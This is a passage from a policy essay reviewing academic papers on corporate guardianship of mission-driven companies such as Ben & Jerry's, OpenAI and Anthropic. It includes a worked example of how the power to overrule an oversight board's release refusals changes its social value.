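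In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced, over the objections of its parent company, Unilever, that it would end sales in the territories Israel had occupied and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever's securities, and the company's market value fell by almost $10 billion, although it had also published disappointing results at about the same time. A year later, Unilever gave the licensee the right to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely. Ben & Jerry's board sued and won a settlement, then sued again. Unilever separated its ice cream business in 2025. The new parent company imposed a term limit that removed the chair and two other directors, and the remaining independent directors resigned. They have challenged the changes in court.

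The directors wanted to stop the sales but ended up making them permanent. Fried and Reiter treat this as a warning about too much power, but it also fits Weiss's argument. The board had enough power to start a public dispute and provoke the boycott, but not enough to stop the sales, because Unilever controlled the business and could end the dispute. OpenAI's directors were in a similar position in 2023 because they could dismiss Altman but not prevent his return.

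The two cases therefore suggest that the worst arrangement gives an overseer enough power to begin a confrontation but too little to finish it. Two cases are very few, and because neither board could hold out, they cannot show what would happen under guardians who could. Fried discloses that he has served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. The authors say they do not know whether guardians whom investors cannot remove are good for society, and they admit that harm to investors need not be a failure if it serves the mission.

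The two papers almost agree about OpenAI's near future. Fried and Reiter doubt that the foundation will repeat the events of 2023 soon, partly because its directors know that engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere, which is the leverage Weiss describes. Fried and Reiter expect the danger to grow over the decades, as new directors replace the present ones and conditions change unpredictably.

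### Who should be able to overrule a refusal?

A body that could always refuse would still make mistakes. Weiss points out that people without a financial interest may be worse at judging a technology than the entrepreneurs who built it. If founders correctly report that a feature is safe, overseers who cannot check this may suspect a selfish motive and block the product anyway. This matters more when the judgment takes technical skill, such as assessing whether an AI system for aiming nuclear missiles might escape control. Outsiders may well have the understanding of society needed to judge whether a music recommender narrows people's tastes.

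An invented example shows the effect that a power to overrule an oversight body can have. Suppose a developer proposes 100 releases. Ten are harmful and would each reduce society's total by 50, while the other 90 are beneficial and would each add 10. A careful overseer blocks eight of the harmful releases and nine of the beneficial ones. A clumsy overseer blocks the same eight harmful releases but 45 beneficial ones. The table shows how much each overseer adds to society's total, depending on who can overrule its refusals.

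| Overseer | Nobody can overrule it | Others reverse 80% of its mistakes and 30% of its correct refusals | Others reverse 80% of all its refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 310 | 262 | 62 |
| Clumsy | −50 | 190 | −10 |

If the people who can dismiss an overseer can usually recognize a mistake, they greatly improve a clumsy overseer and make a careful one only slightly worse. But they remove most of the benefit of a careful overseer if they dislike every refusal. Fried and Reiter expect Anthropic's investors to be the first kind, because they would be unlikely to dismiss the guardians when humanity was really in danger, or would fear the public's reaction if they did. That seems plausible when the danger is obvious but less convincing when experts dispute it, since a blocked release costs investors money whether or not the overseer was right.

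The power to overrule would be safer with a body that is able to judge the decision and doesn't profit from it, such as a court or a public office with its own technical advisers. California's right to hire experts at the foundation's expense is a modest step toward this. But such an office may lack the will or the staff to act, as Fried and Reiter say of the attorneys general, and its head may want a favor from the company or want to pick a fight with it.

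Other checks would limit the damage from a bad refusal without giving control to the people the oversight body restrains. The body could be allowed to block a release for 90 days and required to publish its reasons before renewing the block. Outside specialists could examine its technical claims. A court could remove members who acted dishonestly, but not those whose decisions only lost investors money. Opponents could try to exploit each of these checks. For example, a company that expects a block to lapse in 90 days may wait, so the body would need to be able to renew the block for as long as its reasons remained valid.

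Competition limits what even a well-designed body can achieve. Fried and Reiter argue that guardians at one or two firms will do society little good, because other firms will take up the profitable projects those firms abandon. If a competitor would release an equally dangerous model three months later, a refusal delays the danger by only three months, which may be of little use unless researchers find a defense in that time. An authority with power over every developer would not have this problem, but the agreements that Jennings and Bonta obtained bind only OpenAI.
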